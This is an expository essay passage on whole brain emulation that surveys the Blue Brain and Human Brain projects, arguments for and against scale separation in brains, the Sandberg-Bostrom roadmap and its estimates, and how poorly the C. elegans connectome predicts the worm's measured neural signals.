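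If columns have no function of their own, they may be an incidental result of the rules by which synapses form. Dale Purves and colleagues suggested this in 1992, and *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids* quotes their view as one extreme in the debate. The networks evolved with a penalty on connections make it plausible, since they formed clusters even on a task with no natural division. Still, a by-product of wiring can be useful to the animal, and the absence of a band in one species does not prove that it has no function in another.

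Haueis recommends that neuroscientists stop using "column" as the name of a universal building block but keep it for several local patterns that exist. This fits the evidence better than either abolishing the word or defending the original theory. The cortex has widespread regularities, such as its layers and its main types of neuron, but they are not enough to let an engineer work out one column and copy it.

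### What Blue Brain built

In 2005 Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne with IBM, and chose a column of rodent cortex as its first target. According to *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels*, his guiding conviction was that scientists could begin modelling a brain before they had all the information about it. The main result came in 2015, when Markram, Muller and colleagues published *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*. It presented a digital model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of cortex from two-week-old rats, in the region that receives touch signals from the hind limb.

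The Blue Brain team calculated how wide a cylinder of tissue had to be for the branches of the neurons at its centre to reach their full density, and used that width for the model. The model therefore did not depend on finding a column with natural edges. The cylinder had about 31,000 neurons.

The team had recorded electrically from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. Of these, 2,052 had taken up enough stain for an expert to classify their shape, and the team could trace 1,009 in full. They sorted the shapes into 55 types, and the combinations of shape and electrical behaviour into 207 types. They also had measurements of how densely neurons are packed in each layer, and of the strength and timing of some kinds of synapse.

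The team used rules to fill in the rest. The model needed thirty-one times as many neurons as the thousand they had traced, so they repaired branches that slicing had cut off and generated copies with random variations. They had no usable tracing for three rare types of neuron, so they used the same shape from a neighbouring layer, and they left out two other types.

No one had a wiring diagram of this tissue, so the team derived one from geometry. They placed the neurons in the cylinder and looked for every point where one neuron's axon, its output fibre, passed close to another neuron. This gave far too many possible synapses, so they removed candidates until the density of contacts along each axon and the number of synapses between connected pairs matched biological measurements. About 37 million synapses remained, in 8 million connections, or between four and five synapses per connection.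 On average, each neuron connects directly to slightly under 1 per cent of the others.

The team also had to rely largely on rules to set the properties of these synapses. The 55 types of neuron allow 55 × 55 = 3,025 pairings of sender and receiver, and experimenters had studied only a small share of them. The team based the properties of the rest on similar pairings.

### What the model could and could not show

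Markram and colleagues say that the simulation reproduced a range of experiments on slices and living animals "without parameter tuning". They had fitted the individual neurons to recordings, but did not adjust the network to make its overall activity match the experiments. When they changed the simulated calcium level, the network switched sharply between a state in which neurons fired together and one in which they fired more independently. As in real cortex, some neurons closely followed the activity of the population, while others fired largely independently of it.

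This is an achievement, because a model that matches data its builders did not use is more credible than one they adjusted to fit. The team also showed that sparse measurements constrain one another more than one might think. For example, a neuron's shape and position limit which cells it can reach.

But many other wirings of the 31,000 neurons would probably have passed the same tests, because different circuits can produce similar overall activity. The 6502's averaged signals looked like a brain's, and hundreds of different model crab circuits produced almost the same rhythm. Fitting single neurons has the same weakness, because different mixtures of channels can give the same electrical behaviour.

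The journalist John Horgan had criticised an earlier stage of the project in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*. He complained that it had neither sensory input nor motor output, and that neuroscientists did not know enough about how brains work to decide what to include in a simulation and what to leave out. The 2015 model included simulated fibres from the thalamus, but it still had no body and no task. Nobody could say whether it did the job of a rat's cortex, or what job a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex would do on its own.

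Markram and colleagues acknowledged that they had left out glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), direct electrical connections between neurons, neuromodulators and the changes in synapses that underlie learning. In the crab, neuromodulators alone can start or stop a rhythm. The team could not use the model to find out whether these omissions matter for what the cortex does, because they had no measure of how well the model did it. The model therefore provides little evidence about scale separation.

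### How the Human Brain Project ended

Markram also planned to model a human brain, and Horgan quotes him as saying "we can do it in 10 years". In 2013 the European Union made the Human Brain Project, which Markram led, one of its flagship research programmes, with talk of more than a billion euros in funding over a decade.

The following year, several hundred neuroscientists signed an open letter in which they criticised the project's narrow aims and management and threatened a boycott. Many of them thought it was too early for a large simulation because so little was known about how cortical circuits work. Two of the letter's organisers, Zachary Mainen and Alexandre Pouget, later helped found the International Brain Laboratory. In 2015, after a mediator largely agreed with the critics, the project removed Markram from its leadership and shifted its focus to shared databases, brain atlases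 and computing tools.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after spending about 600 million euros. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a research platform called EBRAINS and models that doctors are testing for planning epilepsy surgery, but no simulation of a human brain. The project failed to deliver what it originally promised, but this is weaker evidence about whether such a simulation is possible, because the project gave up that aim less than two years after it started.

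### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

By 2025 researchers could check some of Blue Brain's rules against actual wiring. The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse as it watched films. The researchers then cut a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, photographed them with electron microscopes and used software to trace the cells. The map has more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million synapses. It is the first at this scale to show both the connections and the activity of many of the same neurons.

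One of the MICrONS studies, by Zhuokun Ding and colleagues, compared each neuron's partners with other neurons that its axon passed closely without making a synapse. The partners responded more like the neuron itself did. Closeness therefore does not fully determine which neurons connect, and a model that places synapses from geometry alone will miss some of the pattern. Casey Schneider-Mizell and colleagues found similar selectivity among inhibitory neurons, many of which connected preferentially to particular groups of excitatory cells rather than to others mixed in among them.

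Blue Brain's builders have since developed a successor with 4.2 million neurons, described in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* (Isbister, Ecker and colleagues, 2026). They also tested a version rewired to follow the targeting rules for inhibitory neurons that electron microscopy had revealed.

Mouse visual cortex has no orientation columns like the ones Hubel and Wiesel described. Neurons that prefer different angles lie side by side in no obvious order, but those with similar preferences still tend to connect to each other. If the cortex has groups of neurons that work together, they may be interleaved in space, and an observer looking for Simon's clusters would miss them.

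The map covers only one mouse, many of its axons still need checking by hand, and fibres from the rest of the brain are cut off at the edge of the block. Like other maps made with electron microscopes, it also leaves out the neurons' ion channels.

### Schierwagen's argument

Before Blue Brain's main result, Schierwagen predicted that such projects would fail for a reason that better data could not fix. He says builders usually blame a brain model's disappointing results on wrong parameters, too little complexity or too little computing power, but he thinks they are missing something fundamental.

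He begins with the way cognitive scientists explain an ability. They break it into simpler abilities, look for a part of the brain that has each one, and then combine the parts. In his notation, a system S has the property P if

P(S) = P₁(S₁) ∧ P₂(S₂) ∧ … ∧ Pₘ(Sₘ)

where the symbol ∧ means "and", and each part Sᵢ has its own simpler property Pᵢ. This works only if a part has the same properties in isolation as it has inside the system. Schierwagen, in *Reverse Engineering for Biologically-Inspired Cognitive Architectures*, a shorter version of the argument, applies the recipe to the cortex. A researcher picks an ability, assumes that columns are the parts, assigns each column a simple function and adds the functions together.

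He then objects that the parts and the functions don't match, since one function may involve cells in many places and one place may serve several functions. He adds that columns vary too much to be the standard part. Anderson's survey and the evidence on columns largely support him, but they count against only one way of dividing the cortex into parts.

He then argues more generally that modular systems are linear, in the sense that they obey a version of the superposition principle, so the behaviour of the whole is a linear combination of what the modules do. Because brains are strongly nonlinear, he concludes that they are not modular and that decomposition does not apply to them.

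A system f is linear in the usual sense if its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each alone:

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

An AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, breaks this rule. It outputs 0 for (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1), so if it were linear it would also output 0 for (1, 1), but it outputs 1. Every digital computer contains many such gates, and engineers test them separately, connect them into adders and connect the adders into processors. Engineers need nonlinear parts because any combination of linear parts is itself linear and so cannot compute AND.

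Nonlinearity even helps keep the parts separate. If a signal passes through twenty linear stages, each of which passes on what it receives plus an error of 0.05 volts, the final error is 1 volt. If each stage instead pushes the signal back to 0 or 5 volts before adding its own error, the error never exceeds 0.05 volts. A designer can then work on one stage without worrying about small faults in the other nineteen.

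Linear systems can also lack modules. If every wall in Simon's four-room example leaks heat equally, the rooms no longer divide into pairs, but their temperatures still obey linear equations. Linearity is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for modularity.

Schierwagen may have been misled by the word "superposition". He cites Andrey Kolmogorov's theorem that any continuous function of several variables can be built from functions of one variable and addition. Mathematicians call this a superposition theorem, but by "superposition" they mean using one function's output as another's input, as in f(g(x)). The functions can be as nonlinear as one likes, and engineers routinely combine modules in this way.

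More charitably, he may mean strong feedback, in which the state of almost every part keeps changing how the others respond. Neuromodulators in the crab do something like this, and such feedback makes parts hard to study alone. But we have to measure how much of it a given brain has, and the amount may differ between the cortex and the spinal cord.

Schierwagen turns to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen for a conclusion that does not depend on the measurements. Rosen defined a complex system as one that has some models no computer can run. Such a system contains loops in which each part depends on the others for its production. For example, enzymes in a cell help make the machinery that makes enzymes. Taking the system apart breaks these loops, so putting the pieces back together does not restore it. Schierwagen classifies the brain as complex in this sense and infers that both analysis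 and reconstruction must fail.

Programmers routinely simulate feedback loops by calculating each part's next state from the present states of all the others. Rosen had something stronger than ordinary feedback in mind, but others have disputed his argument. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart wrote a version of his loop in a standard formal language for computable functions, and Rosen's defenders replied that it did not capture what he meant. Schierwagen offers no measurement showing that the brain is the kind of system Rosen described.

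Without that step, he cannot conclude from "the brain does not decompose" that nobody can duplicate it. The simulated 6502 ran games without anyone first dividing the chip into modules, and a brain would not need to be divided either if the copy were detailed enough.

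## The plan to copy a brain without understanding it

One of the main questions at a May 2007 workshop held by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute was how detailed a copy of a brain would have to be. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the discussion into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, in which they considered scanning a particular brain and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. They called the document a first draft and much of it speculative. Researchers still use its definitions, but they still don't know how detailed the copy would have to be.

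### Scan, translate, run

The plan has three steps. First, technicians would scan the brain by preserving it chemically, cutting it into thin slices and photographing each one, which destroys the brain. The thinnest nerve fibres can be less than 50 nanometres across, so most of the workshop's participants wanted a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software would then translate the images into a model by tracing each neuron from slice to slice, finding the synapses and estimating how each part behaves. Finally, a computer would run the model, together with a simulated body and surroundings.

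According to Sandberg and Bostrom, builders would need a database of the brain's parts and local update rules to copy a brain, but not a theory of the whole brain. The rules give each part's next state from its present state and the signals reaching it. Suppose that perception depends on groups of neurons firing in rhythm, and that the rhythm arises from the properties of those neurons. A model with the right neurons would produce the rhythm even if its builders didn't know about it. Similarly, the simulated 6502 chip ran Donkey Kong from a description of its parts and rules for updating them.

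Sandberg and Bostrom thought that builders would still need some understanding of the brain. Writing the update rules takes a good deal of knowledge about neurons and synapses. Builders also need theories to decide which data matter, and they need some idea of what a brain does so that they can test whether the model is working.

They also distinguished several degrees of success. A crude model might only produce basic brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A better one would behave and learn like a typical member of the species, and the best would keep most of the memories and skills of the individual whose brain was copied. A model of a typical human would be enough for someone who only wanted AGI, but preserving a particular person would require the best kind.

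### How fine the detail has to be

Sandberg and Bostrom ranked possible models on eleven levels. Level 1 represents the brain as abstract modules for different abilities, level 2 as connected brain regions, and level 3 as populations of neurons, each with an average activity. Level 4 has single neurons that send spikes. Level 5 divides each neuron into compartments and adds its ion channels, voltages and currents. Levels 6 to 9 add more of the cell's chemistry, ending with the locations of its protein complexes. Level 10 follows individual molecules, and level 11 adds quantum effects.

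Copying a brain at a lower level requires less theory but more data and computing power. Scientists understand the mechanics of molecules much better than they understand what a brain area does, but a brain has about 10²⁵ molecules.

The plan therefore requires scale separation at some manageable level. Sandberg and Bostrom's example is a laser, in which physicists can predict how the patterns of light grow and decay without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, so predicting the large swirls requires modeling the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulence at every level.

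In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that an emulation would need a model between level 4 and level 6. Two suggested that early emulations might need elements from level 8 or 9. Sandberg and Bostrom then estimated what emulating a human brain would require at each level, and when computers could do it in real time if their performance kept growing at past rates.

| Level | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second | Date from supercomputer trend | Date from ordinary computer trend |
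|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking neurons | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5: ion channels and voltages | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| 10: individual molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The storage figure for level 4 comes from 10¹⁵ synapses at 8 bytes each. For processing, they assumed 10 operations per synapse, a thousand times a second. That gives 10¹⁹ operations per second, ten times the number they printed. On their assumptions, the correction would delay the supercomputer date by only about four years. Level 5 needs about the same storage but 10,000 times the processing, because the model uses shorter time steps and far more arithmetic in each one.

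Sandberg and Bostrom labelled these as the dates when a million dollars would buy enough computing power. But the supercomputer dates appear to start from Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million, so they are better read as dates for the world's fastest machines. Frontier, a supercomputer that cost about $600 million, passed 10¹⁸ operations per second in 2022, only three years after the predicted date of 2019.

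### What counts as an emulation

A computer fast enough to run a level 4 model does not prove that level 4 is detailed enough. To say what "enough" means, Sandberg and Bostrom describe a system by its internal state x, its inputs I and its outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A simulation only has to produce nearly the same outputs from the same inputs and starting state. An emulation must also follow the same rule for how one internal state leads to the next, although it may represent those states differently.

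*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

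Even a good emulation would not match its original exactly for long. Circuits of just three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences in their starting states can grow until the circuits behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard that requires the copy's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might have done.

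Zanichelli and colleagues also define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model needs before they would call it an emulation and not a simulation. They rate models on seven properties, with scales that run between these extremes:

| Property | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or invented | Complete map with verified synapses |
| Neurons included | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body's |
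| Cell types | One | Many, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Plasticity | None | Connections change, grow and disappear |
| Neuron model | Simple units without spikes | Neurons divided into compartments |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback |
| Timing | None, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or faster |

The Blue Brain model of 2015, for example, would rate high for its neurons but low for plasticity and neuromodulation. Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy separately, as something researchers have to measure against biological data, so a model could meet all the minimum requirements and still be inaccurate. They reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90 per cent of the brain's neurons.

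### What researchers could record, map and simulate by 2025

No one had yet recorded 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best results at about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. In mice, researchers had recorded about a million neurons at once, or roughly 1 per cent of the brain. These recordings track calcium, usually 1 to 30 times a second, which is too slow to detect individual spikes in many neurons. Electrodes detect the spikes but record from only a few thousand neurons at once.

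Mapping is in a better state. The cost per neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the mouse's roughly 70 million neurons would cost about $7 billion, and probably more, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Images of a whole mouse brain would take up about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and those of a human brain at least two thousand times as much. The largest human sample mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, of which people fully checked 104.

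A single graphics processor can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. One high-end processor is fast enough, but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. The main hardware limits are now memory and the speed at which processors exchange data, although Sandberg and Bostrom had expected processing speed to be the harder problem. Some teams have run networks of nearly human size with greatly simplified neurons, but these runs test the hardware and provide little evidence about whether the model resembles a brain.

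The shortage of data is more serious than the shortage of hardware. Researchers rarely have both a connectome and recordings from the same animal, and recordings alone often fit many different sets of parameters, as they did in the crab. No one can reliably infer a neuron's behavior from its structure either. This limitation matters more in larger animals, because a laboratory can take years to map a dead brain but has to record a living one while it is active.

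Zanichelli and colleagues also say it is unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Instruments had improved for seventeen years, but researchers still did not know whether the brain has the scale separation that the roadmap assumes.

### Schulman's four layers

Ari Schulman, an editor at the journal The New Atlantis, thinks people expect this separation in brains because they are used to computers. In *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers* (2009), he points out that modern processors accept much the same instructions as processors from decades ago but carry them out very differently, millions of times faster. An old program still works because it depends only on what each instruction does.

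In a later blog post for The New Atlantis, he divides a computer into four layers: the program, the instruction set it is written in, the physical processor that carries out the instructions, and the physical properties that make no difference to the processor. Which properties belong in the last layer depends on how the machine represents its symbols. Colour is irrelevant if the machine stores them as magnetic marks on a tape, but it matters, and magnetism doesn't, if the machine stores them as coloured marks on paper. Someone who examined only the tape could not be sure which properties to copy.

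Schulman argues that to copy a mind onto a computer, researchers would have to identify the brain's equivalent of all four layers. He was responding to an IBM team that had announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. He said the team had treated the neuron as the basic unit, its electrical spikes as the only thing about it that mattered, and the pattern of synapses as the program, and had not justified leaving out everything else.

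His argument against assuming that such a copy would work has four steps:

1. People can copy a computer at one level because causes at that level fully explain what happens there.
2. Computers have such levels because designers separated them, and the designers can supply an exact specification.
3. Nobody designed the brain. We divide it into levels to help us explain it, and what happens at one level may still depend on the details of another.
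4. Anyone who wants to copy it therefore has to show that a neuron, or some other unit, affects the rest of the brain only through known inputs and outputs. They also have to work out from observation how the inputs determine the outputs, and they can never be certain that they have missed nothing.

Schulman applies this to a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in which chips gradually replace a person's neurons. Each chip has the same input-output function as the neuron it replaces, so the person goes on speaking as before. Schulman replies that if neurons do more than the chips, the procedure would slowly kill the brain. Pylyshyn's example can't show that such chips can replace neurons, because it assumes that they can.

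The third step needs some qualification, because lasers have scale separation even though nobody designed atoms to make lasers predictable. Schulman is right that a complete description of a chemical system must include its physics, but an emulation only needs predictions as good as the brain's own noise allows. He is also right that the laser is no evidence about neurons.

### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the 2007 workshop, gives a reason to expect separation in brains even though nobody designed them. He set it out in a blog post called *Signal Processors Decouple* and developed it in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). In outline, it runs:

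1. The brain's main function is to turn signals from the senses, together with what it has stored, into signals that control the body.
2. Like any lump of matter, it has vastly more physical variables than it has signals, and most of them fluctuate for unrelated reasons, such as heat.
3. If those fluctuations could easily disturb the signals, the brain would be unreliable and the animal would be less likely to survive.
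4. Natural selection, like an engineer, must therefore have kept the variables that carry signals largely decoupled from the rest.
5. A copy needs only the variables that carry signals and the rules by which they affect one another.

Hanson cites artificial ears as evidence. A cochlear implant bypasses the damaged hair cells of the inner ear and stimulates the auditory nerve through at most a couple of dozen electrodes. Many deaf people learn to understand speech with one, so a replacement can leave out a great deal and still be useful. But the patient's brain takes months to adapt to the implant, and if the whole brain were a copy, there would be no original brain left to adapt.

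Hanson answers the third step of Schulman's argument by showing that selection can separate levels without a designer, but he does not identify the variables that carry signals. Thompson's evolved circuit relied on physical effects missing from its logic diagram to tell two tones apart. Selection favors blocking random disturbances, but it does not favor blocking an effect regular enough to be useful. The crab's neuromodulators are also signals, and a map of its synapses does not show them. Hanson gives a good reason to think that some manageable set of variables is sufficient, but a weaker reason to think that spikes and synapses are that set.

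### How much error a copy can have

Schulman also asked how accurate a copy would have to be. A duplicate processor that carried out 99.9 per cent of its operations correctly would still make about a million errors when running a program with a billion instructions.

In the comments under Schulman's post, the physicist Mark Gubrud replied that a digital computer with that error rate would crash immediately. He argued that because brains work even though neurons are very unlikely to be even that reliable, a functional copy is unlikely to need very high fidelity. Schulman conceded that high-fidelity simulations of neurons were probably unnecessary, but insisted that nobody knew how much fidelity was enough.

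The noise in neurons leaves less room for error than Gubrud suggests, because random errors cancel out and systematic ones do not. Suppose a brain area averages the signals of 10,000 neurons, each of which varies independently by 10 per cent. The average varies by only

10% / √10,000 = 0.1%

Suppose a slightly wrong update rule makes every neuron in the copy fire 1 per cent too much. No single neuron would look wrong, because a neuron's firing normally varies by much more than 1 per cent. But the average across all the neurons would also be 1 per cent too high, which is ten times the average's normal variation. A mistake in the model of one type of neuron would affect every neuron of that type, so researchers would have to check the behaviour of populations as well as single cells.

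Experiments could decide between Schulman and Hanson one circuit at a time. Researchers could take a small piece of nervous tissue, hold its incoming spikes fixed and vary another physical quantity across its natural range. If Hanson is right that spikes and a few other signals are enough, most such changes should make no difference beyond the usual noise, even over the hours or days in which animals learn. If each more demanding test revealed another quantity that mattered, Schulman's doubts would look better founded.

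Sandberg and Bostrom suggested doing something similar on a computer. Researchers would build the most detailed model they could of a small system, then simplify it step by step until its behaviour noticeably changed. This can test only the details included in the original model. Sandberg and Bostrom also proposed training an animal, scanning its brain and checking whether the emulation remembered what the animal had learned. Success would show that the scan had captured enough to preserve that memory, but failure could mean that the scan was too coarse or that the builders had made a mistake.

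### Debugging a copied brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety and brain-like AI, thinks such mistakes are a serious problem for anyone who hopes to copy a brain without understanding it. He argues against that hope in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), and tentatively associates it with Hanson and with the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad. He expects that if anyone uploads a brain, they will do so by reverse-engineering it.

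The first version of any copy would contain errors that someone would have to find. Engineers can debug a program they wrote because they know what each part is supposed to do. Someone who copied a brain without understanding it might know only that the copy was behaving strangely, and could do little more than change things at random. One of Byrnes's examples is the worm, whose wiring biologists have known for decades. Two other cases show what the debugging might involve.

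When you look to one side, neurons in your hindbrain keep firing to hold your eyes there. One of these neurons on its own would fall silent in about a tenth of a second, but the eyes can stay in place for twenty seconds or so in the dark. In the standard explanation, the neurons keep one another going through feedback. If r is their activity, τ is the time a single neuron takes to fade and w is the strength of the feedback, then

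τ dr/dt = −r + wr

and the activity of the whole group fades over a time of τ/(1 − w). With τ at 0.1 seconds, holding the eyes for 20 seconds requires a w of 0.995. If the copy's feedback were 1 per cent too weak, the eyes would drift back in about 7 seconds. If it were 1 per cent too strong, the activity would grow and the eyes would drift outward.

Someone who knew how this circuit worked would recognise the drift and adjust w. Without that knowledge, they might suspect the eye muscles, the balance organs or many other things. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* mentions a connectome-based model of this circuit in larval zebrafish that accurately predicted its activity, but neuroscientists had known the circuit's function long before anyone mapped it.

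This example also offers some hope to people who want to copy brains. In 2004 Guy Major and colleagues reported that goldfish's ability to hold their gaze changed after the fish were put in surroundings that moved with their eyes. Fish evidently use what they see to tune the feedback. A copy with the right learning rules and a realistic body might therefore correct its own w without anyone having to find the error. But the learning rules are among the hardest things to read from a scan.

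A second case comes from the cerebellum, which helps animals time their movements. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson and colleagues trained individual Purkinje cells in ferrets by repeatedly pairing two signals a fixed fraction of a second apart. The cells learned to pause their firing at about the right moment after the first signal. The team sometimes stimulated the fibres that lead directly to the cell, so that no earlier part of the circuit could supply the timing. They also used a drug to block inhibition from neighbouring cells. The pause was still well timed, so the team concluded that the cell itself stores the interval.

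If they are right, a copy that represented memory only as synapse strengths would lose these intervals. A copied animal might blink at the wrong moment after a warning sound, and a builder who believed that networks of neurons keep time would look for the fault in the connections between them. The same group reported in 2015 that the pause depends on a particular receptor, mGluR7. Seeing the receptor in a scan would be a useful clue, but it would not show what interval the cell had learned.

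Some supporters of uploading accept that they need this kind of molecular detail and hope to get it by measuring more. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan based on expansion microscopy, which swells tissue until its synapses are visible under a light microscope. Researchers would attach fluorescent labels to many kinds of receptor. According to the discussion, the most likely reason for the plan to fail is that researchers may not be able to label enough of the proteins in the cell's membrane. One proposed remedy is to wash out each set of labels and add another. Twenty rounds with five distinguishable colours would identify a hundred proteins, if the tissue survived the washing.

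More measurement could also make debugging easier. Suppose signals pass through a long chain of parts, one of them faulty, and the builders know what the original's signals looked like at every point. They could check the middle of the chain, then the middle of whichever half contained the fault, and so on. Fifty checks would be enough to find one bad part among 10¹⁵, roughly the number of synapses in a human brain, and the builders wouldn't need to know what the parts were for.

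Real brains are full of loops, and a first copy would have many faults, so the search would be much harder than this. It would also require recordings from the individual whose brain the scan destroyed, and nobody can record more than a tiny fraction of a human brain's neurons. Byrnes's argument is therefore strongest for large brains that researchers can map but cannot record in detail. In a small animal, good recordings might replace some of the understanding he thinks is necessary.

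The neuroscientist Randal Koene takes a position between these views. In papers from around 2012, he described emulation as a problem of system identification, which in engineering means working out a model of something from its inputs and outputs. Doing this for a whole brain at once is hopeless, so he proposed dividing the brain into many small communicating pieces, identifying each one separately and using the connectome to join them. Carboncopies, a foundation he co-founded, lists him and Hanson among the contributors to the 2008 roadmap and plans to publish a substantially revised one.

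The pieces must be small because the number of possible input patterns grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A box with 10 inputs, each either on or off, has 1,024 patterns, and an experimenter could test them all. A box with 1,000 inputs has about 10³⁰¹. Many neurons in the cortex have several thousand synapses, so nobody could work out what even one such neuron does by trying every pattern. The experimenter instead needs a model of how neurons combine their inputs, with few enough unknowns to measure.

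On this view, a builder needs to know which signals matter and what kinds of model can describe each piece, but not how the pieces together produce thought. This is close to what Sandberg and Bostrom said, and it seems the most defensible version of copying without understanding. It does not solve Byrnes's problem of what to do when every piece passes its own test but the whole does not work.

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, larval zebrafish and flies. These animals are small enough that researchers can hope to record, disturb and map the nervous system of the same individual. They could then remove details from a model of it one at a time to find out which ones the model needs.

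## The nematode worm and its complete wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long that lives for roughly two weeks. It crawls, feeds, sleeps, follows smells towards food and learns to avoid smells it has encountered alongside something harmful. Most of these worms are hermaphrodites, which have 302 neurons, and biologists can identify each neuron from worm to worm. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of the connections between these neurons, known as a connectome. Decades later, nobody has produced an emulation of the worm that researchers generally accept, which suggests that a connectome does not contain most of what a copy needs.

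White's team spent 15 years on the map. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, could not handle the task, so they traced the neurons through printed photographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles and 600 gap junctions, through which current passes directly from one cell to another. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the map combined parts of five worms, including a larva and a male. Other teams have since mapped about ten worms individually. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two hermaphrodites of the same age, so a model built from one worm's map may not fit activity recorded from another.

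### What the map leaves out

To run the map as a model, a programmer has to know how strongly each synapse acts and whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron. The number and size of the synapses between two neurons roughly indicate the strength. The genes active in the two neurons give clues about whether the connection excites or inhibits, but these can mislead. For example, the neuron AFD is equipped to inhibit its partner AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also signals with neuropeptides.

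One wrong sign can matter a good deal. Suppose two neurons affect each other with strengths w₁ and w₂, and one of them receives a steady input I. In the simplest linear model, that neuron's activity settles at

r = I / (1 − w₁w₂)

If both strengths are 0.9, r is about 5.3 times the input, but changing one of them to −0.9 reduces r to about 0.55 times the input.

The programmer also needs the electrical properties of each neuron. Most of the worm's neurons seem to signal with smoothly varying voltages, and only a few fire spikes. To measure these voltages directly, biologists have to cut through the worm's tough outer layer and hold the animal still, and they can record from only one or a few cells at a time, so they have measured these properties in only a small share of the neurons. In 2013 Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder wrote that without such information nobody could work out the dynamics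 "of even two neurons" from a wiring diagram.

Neurons can also communicate without synapses, by releasing neuropeptides that drift through the fluid between cells and affect any neuron with a suitable receptor. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides and has about 150 receptors for them. Biologists have found 461 pairs in which the peptide activates the receptor. An electron microscope can show where neurons touch, but not which ones communicate through neuropeptides.

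### Comparing the wiring with the signals

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how much the wiring reveals by stimulating neurons one at a time and recording the others. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to purple light and glow more brightly when their calcium level rises, a sign of activity. They held each worm still, aimed a laser at one neuron for up to half a second, watched the rest of the head for 30 seconds, then moved to another neuron.

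Their recordings from 113 worms cover 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs, counting each direction separately. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Many other pairs passed neither this test nor a matching test for the absence of a connection, so the true number is probably higher.

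Pairs of neurons with a direct synapse were more likely to pass the test than pairs without one, but in many directly connected pairs the second neuron did not respond. Because a signal can also take an indirect route, Randi and colleagues built a simulation instead of simply comparing responses with synapse counts. They took the strengths of the connections from the connectome and estimated their signs from gene activity. They then stimulated each simulated neuron and let the signal spread along every path.

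Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have a larger measured one. To judge the overall fit, the team used the statistic

R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − average)²

where the sums run over the pairs of neurons. A perfect prediction scores 1, and someone who guessed the average response for every pair would score 0. The simulation scored below 0.

The team then used a computer to find the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but was still poor, so wrong strengths and signs could not easily explain the whole mismatch. The team therefore looked for signals that bypass the wiring by repeating the experiment on 18 mutant worms with a defect in the release of neuropeptides and some related chemicals. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better than it had predicted normal worms' responses.

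The neuron RID shows why. It has only a few weak outgoing synapses. When Randi and colleagues stimulated it, three types of neuron responded strongly, although the shortest path to any of them crosses two or three synapses and relies on contacts that appear in only one of four connectomes. In the mutants, these responses shrank or disappeared. Across all their data, the team found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in normal worms but not in mutants. Signals between these pairs were about as fast as other signals in the worm, so neuropeptides do more than slowly adjust a neuron's general state, which is all that biologists had mostly assumed they did.

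Neuropeptides probably account for only part of the mismatch. The 53 pairs are 4 per cent of the 1,310, though the search would have missed any pair that also communicates through synapses. More importantly, the wiring still predicted the mutants' responses badly. Randi and colleagues mention other possible causes, including learning, changes in the worm's internal state and mistaken assumptions in their simulation.

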